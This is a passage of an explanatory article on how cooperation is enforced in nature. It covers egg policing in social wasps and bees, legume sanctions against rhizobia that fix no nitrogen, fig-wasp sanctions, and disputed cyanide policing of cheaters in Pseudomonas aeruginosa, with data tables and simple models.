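| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Laying workers, queen present | Laying workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
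| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, a smaller share of workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. The correlation was −0.94, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and it remained strong after a correction for shared ancestry. The pattern also does not depend on the paper wasp alone. In each of the four species where policing is at least 98% effective, fewer than 3% of workers lay eggs, compared with more than 5% in each of the other species.

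With a queen present, more workers laid eggs in species where relatedness was higher (a correlation of 0.82). If workers refrained simply to help their kin, fewer would lay in those species. Policing can explain the observed pattern, because low relatedness gives workers more reason to eat each other's eggs, and effective policing then discourages laying.

Colonies that have lost their queen normally stop policing, and in them the expected effect of kinship returned, with fewer workers laying eggs in species where relatedness was higher (a correlation of −0.79). The model for queenless colonies predicts this trend but overestimates how many workers lay. Its simplest version gives a laying share of 1 − R, where R is relatedness. That is 70% for the honeybee and 38% for the saxon wasp, compared with the 36% and 12% observed. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe the honeybee result as close to a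 prediction of 54%, but that figure is for an unpoliced colony that still has its queen. The model's predictions would be lower if productivity fell more steeply as more workers laid.

### Voluntary and enforced altruism

Ratnieks and Wenseleers call a worker's altruism voluntary if selection would favour it without coercion, and enforced if selection favours it because of coercion. In the model, 46% of honeybee workers would still work without policing. Nearly all workers do work, and if that is because policing makes laying pointless, the altruism of the other 54% is enforced. Altruism can be enforced without physically compelling the worker, since egg-eating leaves the layer unharmed. Some ants, however, attack laying nestmates, whose ovaries can shrink as a result.

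A correlation across ten species is good evidence that effective policing and restraint go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Workers might police more effectively because they have fewer eggs to find. The nine wasp species also belong to one family, so they share much of their biology.

The queenless colonies are evidence that workers in the most restrained species can still lay eggs. More than a third of honeybee workers had active ovaries a month after researchers removed the queen. But removing her changes more than policing, because workers also stop detecting her pheromones and lose less by laying, since the colony can no longer raise new queens. In the model, that smaller loss alone raises the stable share of layers from 33% to 50% when R is 0.5.

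The comparison within species also suggests that moderate policing deters few workers. Saxon and Norwegian wasps destroy most worker-laid eggs, yet about the same share of workers lay whether or not the colony has a queen. That share increases greatly after queen loss in the honeybee, the common wasp and the German wasp, where policing is nearly perfect.

Workers in several groups of ants, including fire ants, have no ovaries. Wenseleers and colleagues think acquiescence could eventually lead to this kind of permanent sterility, but note that nobody knows whether the ancestors of these ants policed eggs.

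### Control over which larvae become queens

A female larva can also cheat by becoming a queen when the colony needs her as a worker. She is more closely related to her own offspring than to a sister's, so she usually gains by becoming a queen. In honeybees and most stingless bees, workers prevent this by feeding most larvae too little to grow to a queen's size. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) reports that only about 0.02% of honeybee females become queens over a season, whereas 56% would be expected to if larvae could choose.

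Some larvae evade control by becoming queens without the extra food. *Working-class royalty* (Wenseleers, Ratnieks and colleagues, 2005) describes these dwarf queens in the Brazilian stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, whose workers build a few large cells for normal queens and many small ones for workers. Brood cells from 19 colonies contained 11,495 workers, 11 normal queens and 68 dwarf queens. The dwarf queens had grown in worker cells and weighed about the same as workers, while normal queens weighed more than twice as much.

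Dwarfs therefore made up 86% of the queens reared but only 0.6% of the females in worker cells. They headed only 12 of 54 colonies (22%), which implies that a dwarf is about 4.6% as likely as a normal queen to head one. Workers contribute to this difference by killing many dwarfs while keeping normal queens in reserve.

Wenseleers and colleagues extended their model to larvae and treated this selective killing as policing. If the mother queen mated once and lays all the male eggs, larvae should never become dwarfs when

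S < 4q/n,

where S is now a dwarf's survival relative to a normal queen's, q the number of queen cells and n the number of worker cells. *Schwarziana* combs have about 1,000 worker cells per queen cell, so S would have to be below 0.4%. At 4.6%, killing alone is not enough to explain why dwarfs are so rare. Their ovaries also weigh about a third less than those of normal queens, which suggests that they lay fewer eggs. The model leaves out this disadvantage, which probably makes becoming a dwarf even less worthwhile.

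*Melipona*, another group of stingless bees, has no such control over larvae. Queens and workers are the same size and develop in identical sealed cells, each with enough food to produce either. In four species, between 5% and 16% of females became queens, far more than the colonies could use. The original model predicted 14% to 20%. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (2024) used measurements from eight species, including a higher estimate of the harm from surplus queens, and predicted about 10%. The observed average in those species was 8.4%.

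Kinship seems to restrain larvae somewhat from becoming queens. Surplus queens reduce the number of males a colony can raise, and a larva loses more when those males are her sisters' sons than when they are her brothers. As expected, 15.8% of females became queens in the species where the queen produced all the males, compared with 5.1% in the species where workers produced nearly all of them. The other two species fell in between, but four species are too few to establish the pattern.

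*Melipona* workers kill the surplus queens soon after they emerge, yet larvae keep becoming queens. The killing does little to deter them because every *Melipona* queen has the same origin and faces the same risk, whereas a *Schwarziana* dwarf competes with normal queens that the workers spare. In the model, S cancels out when the number of special queen cells is zero, so a larva's chance of success relative to her rivals stays the same however many queens the workers kill.

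## Do legumes penalise bacteria that fix no nitrogen, and does it work?

A penalty that falls harder on cheaters than on their rivals can change who reproduces, unlike the killing of surplus *Melipona* queens. Legumes such as peas, beans and clover appear to impose such a penalty on the bacteria in their roots.

### Nitrogen for carbon

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins but cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air. Soil bacteria called rhizobia turn the gas into ammonia, which is called nitrogen fixation, and legumes house them in exchange for the ammonia. The root releases compounds called flavonoids, compatible rhizobia respond with their own signalling molecules, and a root hair curls around the bacteria and traps them. They move into the root, which grows a small swelling called a nodule around them. Inside, they multiply, and many turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen.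 The plant supplies them with carbon compounds from photosynthesis. When the nodule dies, far more rhizobia return to the soil than entered the nodule.

Nodules begin to form before any bacterium in them fixes nitrogen, as Underwood and Poole (2026) point out in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*. A strain that won't fix nitrogen may therefore enter a nodule as easily as one that will. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to reproduce, and several strains usually share a plant, so each strain would do best by multiplying while the others supplied the plant with nitrogen.

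Suppose a strain occupies a fraction f of a plant's nodules, and fixing nitrogen costs it a fraction c of its reproduction. If every nodule fixed nitrogen, the healthier plant would make more carbon and reproduction in all the nodules would rise by a fraction b. The strain's own work produces only a share f of that rise, so fixing pays only when

fb > c.

With c = 0.2, b = 1 and f = 0.1, the strain gets back 0.1 for a cost of 0.2, so it does better by withholding. Now let the plant cut reproduction by a fraction L in any nodule that fixes nothing. Fixing then pays when

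fb + L > c,

which is the general enforcement condition for perfect detection, with the shared benefit added. If L is 0.5, fixing pays however few nodules the strain occupies.

Stuart West and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2002 with more detailed models, in which nitrogen fixation evolves when plants give more to the nodules that fix more. Rhizobia might also gain from fixing nitrogen because it helps the whole plant grow, or because a healthy plant leaks more food to their relatives in the nearby soil, but in the models these benefits favour little fixation. *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, published the same year by West, Kiers and colleagues, used another model and found that plants benefit from imposing sanctions. A plant can give the carbon it withholds from a poor nodule to a better one, so it needs no further incentive to enforce.

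### Soybeans in argon

To test whether legumes penalise cheaters, researchers needed some that differed from cooperators only in how much nitrogen they fixed. In 2003 Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison created them by giving soybeans a single strain of rhizobia and replacing the air around some nodules with 80% argon and 20% oxygen. About 0.03% nitrogen gas remained, which they estimated would reduce fixation to 1% of normal.

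| What received argon | Sample | Length | Where fixing rhizobia were more numerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plants | 11 pairs of plants | About 3 months | Nodules, root surface and surrounding sand |
| Half of each root system | 12 plants | 5 weeks | Nodules and surrounding water, with no clear difference on the root surface |
| One of two matched nodules on a plant | 6 repeats | 10 days | Nodules, including per gram of nodule |

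Plants that spent three months in argon had almost no source of nitrogen, so their rhizobia might have done badly just because the plants were starving. The half-root test avoids this problem because both groups of nodules grew on the same plant. The nodules in air grew heavier and held more rhizobia than those in argon. Across the experiments, preventing fixation reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about 50%. Rhizobia that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sterile sand.

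A shortage of nitrogen in the bacteria themselves, without any action by the plant, seems unlikely to explain the argon result. Kiers and her colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would supply enough nitrogen for the bacteria to quadruple in number during the ten-day test, and nodules also import nitrogen from the rest of the plant.

A reduced oxygen supply seemed to be the main cause. Rhizobia need oxygen to respire, and the plant controls how much passes through a barrier into the nodule. The researchers used light to track oxygen inside living nodules, which contain leghaemoglobin, a protein that changes colour as it binds oxygen. Within 48 hours, nodules in argon let in less oxygen and contained less of it. If the plant had instead cut their sugar enough to slow respiration, oxygen would have built up. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from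 symbiotic microbes* (2022) still accepts the oxygen explanation for soybean, though poor nodules have since been found to receive less carbon in experiments on peas.

Experiments in argon may understate the benefit of cheating. The enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy in argon but releases hydrogen instead of making ammonia. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (2020) notes that these bacteria may not get the benefit a true low-fixing strain would get from fixing less. The 50% figure therefore estimates the penalty L, and a real cheater's overall disadvantage could be smaller.

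Plants also seem to penalise partial cheating in proportion to the nitrogen withheld. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) adjusted the gas so that soybean rhizobia fixed about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed. With such a graded penalty, a strain cannot avoid all punishment by fixing just over some minimum amount.

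Pea bacteroids, unlike those of soybean, can't resume reproducing after the nodule dies. Only the nodule's undifferentiated bacteria, which never fixed nitrogen, leave descendants in the soil, so starving a bacteroid has no direct effect on the next generation. However, a nodule's occupants usually descend from one cell, which makes the bacteroids and the reproductive bacteria clones. Ryoko Oono and colleagues found in 2011 that when non-reproductive bacteroids couldn't fix nitrogen because argon had replaced it in the air, the fitness of their reproductive clonemates fell.

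### Choosing partners or penalising them

Sanctions would matter less if plants could exclude bad partners from the start. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, tested whether they can by disabling *nifH*, a gene rhizobia need to fix nitrogen, in a strain that nodulates peas. They gave plants the normal and mutant strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1, then stained the roots so that one strain turned blue and the other magenta. Each plant had about 183 nodules.

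The peas showed no preference for the normal strain when nodules formed. The line relating that strain's share of nodules to its share of the mixture had a slope of 0.99, where 1 means no choice. But the plants did treat the nodules differently once they had formed. After three weeks, nodules with the normal strain covered an average of 1.20 square millimetres, and those with the mutant about 0.52.

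Other legumes seem to choose their partners. Regus, Gano and colleagues (2014, *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus*) grew a wild Californian species, *Lotus strigosus*, with equal numbers of a strain that helps the plant and one that doesn't. The unhelpful strain was in only 13% of the nodules they tested, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It formed plenty of nodules when it was the only strain available, and earlier tests had found it no weaker in competition outside the plant.

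The results may differ because of what the plants could recognise. The *Lotus* strains came from the wild and differed in many genes, so the plant could have responded to some surface molecule or signal that happened to accompany good fixation. Westhoek's strains differed only in *nifH*, which rhizobia don't switch on until they are inside the root. Many mutations can ruin a good strain, and a plant that evolved to recognise one of them would remain vulnerable to the rest. Bacteria also evolve much faster than their hosts, so Westhoek and colleagues argue that partner choice would eventually fail. A sanction works against any defect that lowers the nitrogen supply, including ones the plant has never encountered.

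Signals still influence which bacteria get into the plant, and those signals can be misleading. Yoder and Tiffin (2017) modelled plants and bacteria that evolve together, where the outcome depends on the bacteria's signals as well as their performance. They proposed the model to explain why partner quality varies so much in natural populations, when sanctions alone should have removed that variation.

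### Penalties that depend on the alternatives

Plants in the field rarely choose between a perfect strain and a useless one. In 2021 Westhoek and colleagues gave peas a strain that fixed about 30% as much nitrogen as a normal strain. Its nodules grew large when the only other strain fixed nothing, but stayed small and white when the normal strain was present. In the latter case, the plant supplied them with less carbon even before any difference in size appeared.

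To test how far this comparison extends, Underwood and Poole split each pea plant's roots between two pots, with a good strain in one and the mediocre strain in the other. The mediocre strain's nodules were as small as when both strains shared each pot. Peas must therefore compare nodules across the whole root system, or compare each nodule with the nitrogen status of the whole plant.

The plants also detected fairly small shortfalls in nitrogen fixation. The mediocre strain fixed about 43% as much nitrogen as the good one, and a third strain fixed 67%. The third strain's nodules shrank when competing with the good strain but not with the mediocre one. The mediocre strain's nodules shrank when competing with either of the other two.

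A relative standard works less well when the mediocre strain is common. When Underwood and Poole changed the ratio of the two strains, the mediocre strain's nodules grew larger as it occupied more of the root. A plant that depends on mediocre nodules for most of its nitrogen would harm itself by starving them. The penalty L in the condition fb + L > c therefore shrinks as the mediocre strain spreads. If L falls below what the strain saves by fixing less, sanctions that would have kept it rare may fail to remove it once it is common. Underwood and Poole conclude that a dominant strain escapes sanctions, although in their data its nodules never quite reached the size of the good strain's.

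A strain that fixes no nitrogen should not be able to hide this way, because a plant gains nothing by feeding it. In *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017) started with a mixture in which only 1% of the bacteria could fix nitrogen, and passed it through four successive sets of 20 *Mimosa pudica* plants. Their simulations predicted that fixers could spread even from this low share, and the experiment supported the prediction. The chance of fixers spreading depended on how many bacteria and plants there were at the start, and on how long each cycle lasted.

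### When the penalty takes effect

The length of the cycle matters because a smaller nodule does not immediately contain fewer reproductive bacteria. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, counted the bacteria in pea nodules four weeks after infection. Penalised nodules held fewer bacteroids. Their undifferentiated bacteria, the ones that can reproduce, were smaller, which suggests starvation, but there were no fewer of them. Nodules that fixed no nitrogen held more undifferentiated bacteria than healthy nodules did.

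The number of living bacteria in penalised nodules collapsed later, and Westhoek's 2021 experiments found far fewer by eight weeks. A non-fixing strain that left the root after four weeks would therefore have lost little in numbers, although its small, starved cells might survive less well in the soil. Nodule size is a poor measure of how many bacteria a strain will contribute to the next generation, even though it is a good measure of what the plant invests in the nodule.

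Some experiments have found no penalty in that sense. Westhoek and colleagues discuss earlier work in which soybean nodules with a non-fixing mutant contained as many bacteria as normal nodules for at least five weeks. In 2025 Brar and colleagues reported that non-fixing bacteria in alfalfa could escape sanctions and grow as parasites. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* (Lepetit and Brouquisse, 2023) also cites several reports that mutations which stop fixation do not always reduce the bacteria's reproduction.

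Experiments that follow strains through several generations of plants give a better answer, because they include everything that happens to the bacteria between one root and the next. The *Mimosa* experiment did this, as did one on barrel medick, a relative of alfalfa. *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2020) describes how, in the barrel medick experiment, the more beneficial of the starting strains quickly became more common on all five plant lines. Sanctions may not have caused all of the increase, since the plants could also have favoured some strains as they entered the roots. But both experiments show that growing on legumes can make a bacterial population more helpful.

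### Why poor strains persist

If a non-fixing strain had half the fitness of a normal one and arose by mutation at a rate of 0.0001, mutation and selection would balance when it made up about 0.02% of the population. Yet strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils. Strains of intermediate quality are especially common, which makes sense if plants tolerate them when nothing better is available. Something else must protect the other ineffective strains from selection.

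#### Shared nodules

A poor strain might avoid punishment by sharing a nodule with a good one. Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues used DNA fingerprinting to show that such mixed nodules are common in lupines in the field (*Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, 2007). Estimates elsewhere range from 2% to 74% of nodules.

Westhoek and colleagues explain much of this range with a simple model. If p is the share of fixing bacteria in the soil, q the share of non-fixing ones and ε the chance that two bacteria enter a nodule together, the frequency of mixed nodules is

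F = pqε.

In the pea experiments, mixed nodules averaged about 2% of all nodules across the three ratios, which implies that ε was roughly 0.15. The share of the non-fixing strain's nodules that also contain fixers is F/q, or about pε. This share is about 15% when non-fixers are rare, because p is then close to 1, and much lower when they are common. Mixed nodules therefore shelter cheaters most when they are rare, which is when they most need it. Mixed nodules also become more frequent when the soil contains more rhizobia. In the same experiments, a tenfold increase in density raised their frequency by almost two percentage points.

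How much a non-fixing strain benefits from sharing a nodule with a fixing strain depends on whether the plant can penalise individual cells within the nodule. This is possible in principle, because each infected plant cell usually contains only one strain.

| Host | What researchers compared in mixed nodules | Did cells with the non-fixing strain fare worse? |
|---|---|---|
| *Mimosa pudica* | Survival of the two strains | Yes |
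| *Lotus strigosus* and *Lotus japonicus* | How early infected cells died | Yes |
| Soybean | Chemical make-up of each strain's sector | No clear difference |
| Pea | Number of bacteroids, size of bacteria and death of infected cells | No |

Underwood and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because bacteroids in peas have no descendants, so killing the cells that contain them would not directly harm the bacteria that do reproduce, as it would in *Mimosa* and *Lotus*. But this doesn't explain soybean, whose bacteroids can reproduce.

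Peas appear to treat a nodule shared by fixing and non-fixing strains as a single nodule of middling quality. Underwood and colleagues found that mixed nodules contained fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the fixing strain, but more than nodules with only the non-fixing strain. They conclude that sharing a nodule is not a very effective way to cheat, because a non-fixer that takes up much of the nodule triggers a penalty against itself. However, its partner suffers the same penalty. In the 21 mixed nodules they analysed, the non-fixing strain had more reproductive bacteria than the fixing strain. Under the detection rule, mixed nodules raise q, the rate at which a penalty hits cooperators, and so narrow the gap between the two strains' penalty rates.

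Punishing cells within mixed nodules may also weaken a plant's defences against other attackers. *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) reports that plants which are better at this punishment are less able to defend themselves.

#### Fertilised soil

Biologists expected sanctions to weaken in fertilised soil, where a legume can get nitrogen more easily from the ground. Regus and colleagues tested this by giving some of their *Lotus strigosus* plants enough nitrate for maximum growth. In the autumn experiment, these plants gained nothing from rhizobia, but they still favoured the strains that fix nitrogen. Those strains had more bacteria per plant than the non-fixing strain in 11 of 12 combinations of strain, season and fertiliser, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

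A close relative, *Lotus japonicus*, responded differently. *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* reports that fertilised plants stopped distinguishing between good and bad strains and made tiny nodules that held few bacteria of either kind. This saves the plant carbon, but it also removes the advantage good strains would have had.

In soybeans, Kiers and colleagues found that nitrate made sanctions more severe. But *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes the same experiment as a proportional reduction in both good and bad nodules, which would leave the good ones' relative advantage unchanged. The field evidence is also inconsistent. One long-term study linked added nitrogen to a decline in beneficial rhizobia, possibly because there were fewer legumes, while another found that farming methods had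 little effect. Fertiliser may therefore protect poor strains in some places, but it can't explain their survival in general.

#### Differences among hosts

Plants of the same species can differ in how strongly they favour good strains. In the barrel medick experiment, even the less choosy lines made the better strain more common, so moderate differences may not matter much. Crops could be different. Kiers, Hutton and Denison argued in 2007 that breeding had weakened legumes' defences against ineffective rhizobia.

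*An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* suggests how breeders could look for plants that punish cheating more strictly. They would slowly lower the nitrogen gas around a single nodule while shining light through it to measure its oxygen. The nitrogen level at which oxygen began to fall would show how much cheating that plant tolerates.

#### Life in the soil

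Rhizobia can spend years in the soil between hosts, and selection there has nothing to do with helping plants. A strain that fixes little nitrogen may survive drought, hunger or predators better than its rivals. It may also leave the root with larger reserves. Some rhizobia store carbon as a compound called PHB instead of using it for fixation, and those with large reserves can reproduce up to threefold without outside carbon. Counting the bacteria in a nodule would not reveal this advantage.

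Other strains manipulate the plant by interfering with ethylene, a plant hormone. Denison and colleagues found that these rhizobia accumulated more resources in their nodules. The plant's response depends on chemical signals that bacteria can alter, so such a strain could prosper without fixing more nitrogen.

### Punishment or by-product

In 2010 the economist Glen Weyl, the biologist Megan Frederickson and two colleagues questioned whether plants punish rhizobia. They treated the plant as an employer and used the economic theory of employment contracts to distinguish two explanations. In one, hosts evolved sanctions specifically because partners cheat. In the other, called partner-fidelity feedback, a bacterium that helps its host automatically gets more in return. A plant that sends more resources to its healthier parts would also give less to nodules that fix little nitrogen, even if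 it had never encountered a cheater. Weyl and colleagues judged that the published evidence on legumes fitted this second explanation better, and that punishment that also harms the host was unlikely to evolve from scratch.

Supporters of sanctions have taken the argument seriously. The reviewers of Daubech and colleagues' *Mimosa* paper, including Denison, said the results were consistent with partner-fidelity feedback. Plant cells that contain non-fixing bacteria may simply do badly, and the bacteria inside them may do badly as a result.

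Akçay and Simms (2011), in *Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, offer an account between the two. In their model, the plant and each nodule bargain biochemically over how much carbon to exchange for how much nitrogen. More cooperative rhizobia get better terms, so the exchange itself has the effect of a sanction.

Underwood and Poole consider another version of the by-product explanation, in which an active nodule may draw in more carbon simply because fixation uses a lot of energy. They reply that this would also reward bacteria for using energy to reproduce, which would favour cheaters. Cheaters do persist, though, which weakens this objection. They also reply that the idea conflicts with earlier experiments, and the strongest evidence comes from those with argon. Nodules in argon kept using energy without producing ammonia, yet they still fared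 worse, so the plant must respond to something other than energy use.

The plant also seems to actively shut down poor nodules, beyond cutting their supplies. In soybean, the oxygen barrier tightened within two days, with no sign that the nodules were short of sugar. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) found that nodules without fixation lost proteins typical of a working partnership and switched on several markers of defence against disease. But nodules in the same study changed in similar ways when the plants received plenty of nitrogen fertiliser. The plant may therefore have a general way of shutting down nodules it doesn't need, and use it on cheaters too.

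The comparison between separate pots shows that a nodule's fate depends on the rest of the plant. This would happen if the plant evaluated its partners or if nodules merely competed for a limited supply of carbon, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A strain that loses half its offspring is under the same selection whether the plant evolved to punish it or to stop wasting carbon. Why the response evolved matters more for how long the penalty will last. If the response takes resources to maintain and evolved only to catch cheaters, plants could lose it once cheaters became rare. A response that saves carbon every time a nodule fails would persist even without cheaters. West's model, in which sanctions benefit the plant that imposes them, comes close to the carbon-saving view.

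### Fig trees and their wasps

There is better evidence that legumes penalise bacteria that fix no nitrogen than that stronger penalties make these cheaters rarer in nature. Fig trees provide some of the missing evidence. A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers that female wasps enter to lay eggs. The wasps pollinate the flowers, and their larvae eat some of the developing seeds. The tree can't assess a wasp before she lays, so it can't choose its partners. But it can drop a fig that received too little pollen, along with the larvae inside. Yuccas similarly drop flowers in which moths have laid too many eggs.

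In 2010 Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre compared several fig species in Panama. They introduced wasps with and without pollen into figs and measured how many offspring each kind produced. In fig species whose wasps must spend time and effort to pollinate, wasps without pollen had fewer offspring, but the size of this penalty varied between species. Wild wasps without pollen were more common in species with weaker penalties. Passive pollinators, which spread pollen just by moving around with it on their bodies, have little to gain by cheating, and their trees imposed no such penalty.

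Jandér and Herre found the most cheaters where sanctions were weakest. This is the opposite of what we would expect under the most obvious alternative explanation, that trees lost their sanctions because cheaters were rare. The correlation covers only a few species, though, and could have other causes.

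## Do Pseudomonas bacteria poison the cheaters among them?

Bees and wasps can police their nestmates because they can smell whose eggs they are eating. A bacterium can't inspect its neighbours this way, but it could release a poison that mainly harms cells that have stopped cooperating. In 2015, microbiologists reported that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which sometimes infects people, does this with hydrogen cyanide. Another group tested the claim four years later and rejected it.

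### One receptor, two systems

*P. aeruginosa* uses quorum sensing, a form of signalling that switches genes on when the population is dense. Each cell makes a small signal molecule that leaks into its surroundings. The signal accumulates as the cells multiply, until enough of it binds to receptors inside the cells to switch those genes on.

The bacterium has two linked systems of this kind. In the first, the enzyme LasI makes the signal and the receptor LasR responds to it. LasR switches on genes for proteases, enzymes that the cell secretes to digest protein. It also switches on the second system, in which RhlI makes a different signal and RhlR responds. RhlR increases protease production further and helps switch on the *hcn* genes, which the cell needs to make cyanide.

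A mutation that breaks LasR therefore largely shuts down both systems. The *lasR* mutant secretes little protease and very little cyanide, but it can live on the protein that its neighbours digest. The two groups disagree about whether the mutant has also lost its protection against cyanide, which would let normal cells poison it at little risk to themselves.

Microbiologists usually study these cheaters by growing the bacteria on casein, a milk protein. Cells can't absorb casein until proteases have cut it into small pieces, which any cell can then take up. Each day, the researchers move a small sample, often 50 microlitres, into about 4 millilitres of fresh casein broth. The culture must grow about 80-fold to recover, or a little over six doublings. To count the cheaters, the researchers transfer about 100 colonies to a plate of skim-milk jelly. Colonies that secrete protease clear a halo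 around themselves, so a missing halo identifies a *lasR* mutant.

*lasR* mutants usually appear after 10 to 20 days and level off at 20% to 40% of the population. That is far more cheating than in a honeybee colony, but it's surprising that the mutants level off at all, because every cell in a well-shaken tube has access to the same digested protein. A mutant saves the resources needed to make protease whether it is rare or common, so its share should keep rising. In some cultures it does, until too few cooperators remain to feed everyone and the culture collapses because it can't regrow 80-fold in a day.

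### The case for cyanide

Cyanide blocks an enzyme that most cells need to respire with oxygen. Poisoned cells also produce reactive oxygen species, such as hydrogen peroxide, which damage them further. Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015), in *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, tested cooperators that had a working LasR but lacked either RhlR or the ability to make cyanide. Neither kind could control *lasR* mutants. In cultures without cyanide, cheaters could reach 80% to 90% of the population before it collapsed. Wang and colleagues also found that cells that made cyanide grew more slowly than cells that didn't when each kind was grown separately.

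Cyanide in a shared broth reaches cooperators as well as cheaters, so policing depends on how much more it harms the cheaters. Suppose a cheater saves g by not making protease and c by not making cyanide. If the poison costs a cheater L₁ and a cooperator L₂, cheaters do worse than cooperators only when

L₁ − L₂ > g + c.

This condition can't hold when cheaters are rare, because *lasR* mutants that start at 1% of a culture increase. When their share is stable at 20%, the two sides of the condition must be equal. For cyanide to explain the plateau, it must therefore harm cheaters more, relative to cooperators, as cheaters spread. We might expect the opposite, since cooperators make the cyanide and are most numerous when cheaters are rare.

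Cooperators may solve this problem by making more cyanide when cheaters are present. In *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that RhlR activity in cooperators nearly doubled when *lasR* mutants made up 10% of the culture. The *rhlR* gene also became more active when a membrane separated the two types, so cooperators must respond to a dissolved substance rather than to contact with cheaters.

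This response occurred only in broth that contained ammonium, a source of nitrogen. Cells can turn the amino acid glycine into cyanide or break it down to release ammonia. When the broth already supplied ammonium, they broke down less glycine, which left more for cyanide. In seven-day experiments that began with 1% cheaters, the cheaters' share settled at about 20% with ammonium. Without ammonium, their share rose rapidly in all five cultures, and four of the cultures collapsed.

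The ammonium result has another possible explanation. Without ammonium, the bacteria must also get their nitrogen from casein, so they depend more on protease and cooperation may be a greater burden. Yan and colleagues provided better evidence by removing the cells from mixed cultures and adding the remaining fluid to growing *lasR* mutants. Fluid from cultures with ammonium slowed the mutants' growth, but fluid from cultures whose cooperators couldn't make cyanide did not. They didn't test the fluid on normal cells, so the experiment shows that the cultures became toxic, but not that they harmed cheaters more than normal cells.

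A second paper, *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations* (Yan, Asfahl and colleagues, 2019), compared how cyanide affects normal bacteria, which cooperate, and *lasR* mutants, which cheat. The researchers added cyanide to separate cultures of each and counted the cells after 16 hours. The dose that halved the number of cells was about 470 micromolar for normal bacteria and 60 micromolar for the mutants. A concentration between these two would harm cheaters much more than cooperators.

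Yan and colleagues traced the difference to Cio, an enzyme that lets cells keep respiring when cyanide blocks their usual respiratory enzyme. Normal cells switched on one of the genes for Cio about eight times as strongly as mutants without quorum sensing, but only when cyanide was present. When the researchers deleted this gene from cooperators, *lasR* mutants rose from 1% to about 50% of the culture within three days, whereas they levelled off at 20% when grown with normal cooperators. The researchers could not keep the cultures with the altered cooperators going past the fifth day.

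Copper sulphate, which reduces Cio without much affecting cyanide production, also let cheaters exceed 60% and led to collapse. Catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, had the same effects. This suggests cyanide restrains cheaters partly through the reactive oxygen it causes them to make.

These experiments show that Cio helps cooperators compete, but they are weaker evidence that cyanide harms cheaters. A cooperator without Cio may lose because it poisons itself. In the same paper, cooperators without Cio still made cyanide, yet on their own they grew as well as normal cells in casein broth. Enough cyanide to hold back a cheater that lacks Cio should have held them back too. Extra cyanide production when cheaters are present could explain the discrepancy, although total cyanide in the mixed cultures was about the same whether or not the cooperators had Cio.

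### Cheaters that tolerate cyanide

If cyanide restrains cheaters, they should do better next to cooperators that can't make cyanide. In *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019) mixed 1% *lasR* mutants, which are the cheaters, with 99% of either normal cells or cells that lacked the cyanide gene *hcnB*. After 24 hours, the mutants had outgrown both kinds of cooperator by about the same margin.

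They ran this test with both high and low aeration. Low aeration increases cyanide production and keeps the gas from escaping, and cyanide in these cultures reached about 100 micromolar. They detected none under high aeration, which matched the conditions of the earlier policing experiments. At both aeration levels, the mutants did as well beside cyanide producers as beside non-producers.

Normal cells and *hcnB* mutants grew equally well on their own, so making cyanide had no measurable effect on growth. If it had slowed the cooperators, that could have hidden an equal penalty on cheaters. Wang and colleagues, however, found that their cyanide-free mutant grew much faster than normal cells. Smith and colleagues could not explain why the results differed.

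Adding 100 micromolar cyanide to separate cultures slowed normal cells and *lasR* mutants equally. A strain that lacked both Cio and a second group of resistance genes grew far worse, which confirmed that the dose was high enough to be harmful. At a lower dose, cyanide switched on the second group of genes in *lasR* mutants without quorum sensing. The genes for Cio were already fairly active in those mutants once the culture became dense. On this account, a cheater that stops making protease keeps its protection against cyanide because the two are regulated differently.

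If Smith and colleagues are right, *lasR* mutants already resist cyanide, which would also explain why they have never seemed to evolve resistance. If cyanide holds these mutants back, any that acquired resistance should spread. Yet Yan and colleagues noted in 2019 that no such variants had appeared even in experiments lasting 30 days, and suggested that selection for them might be too weak.

### Where the experiments differ

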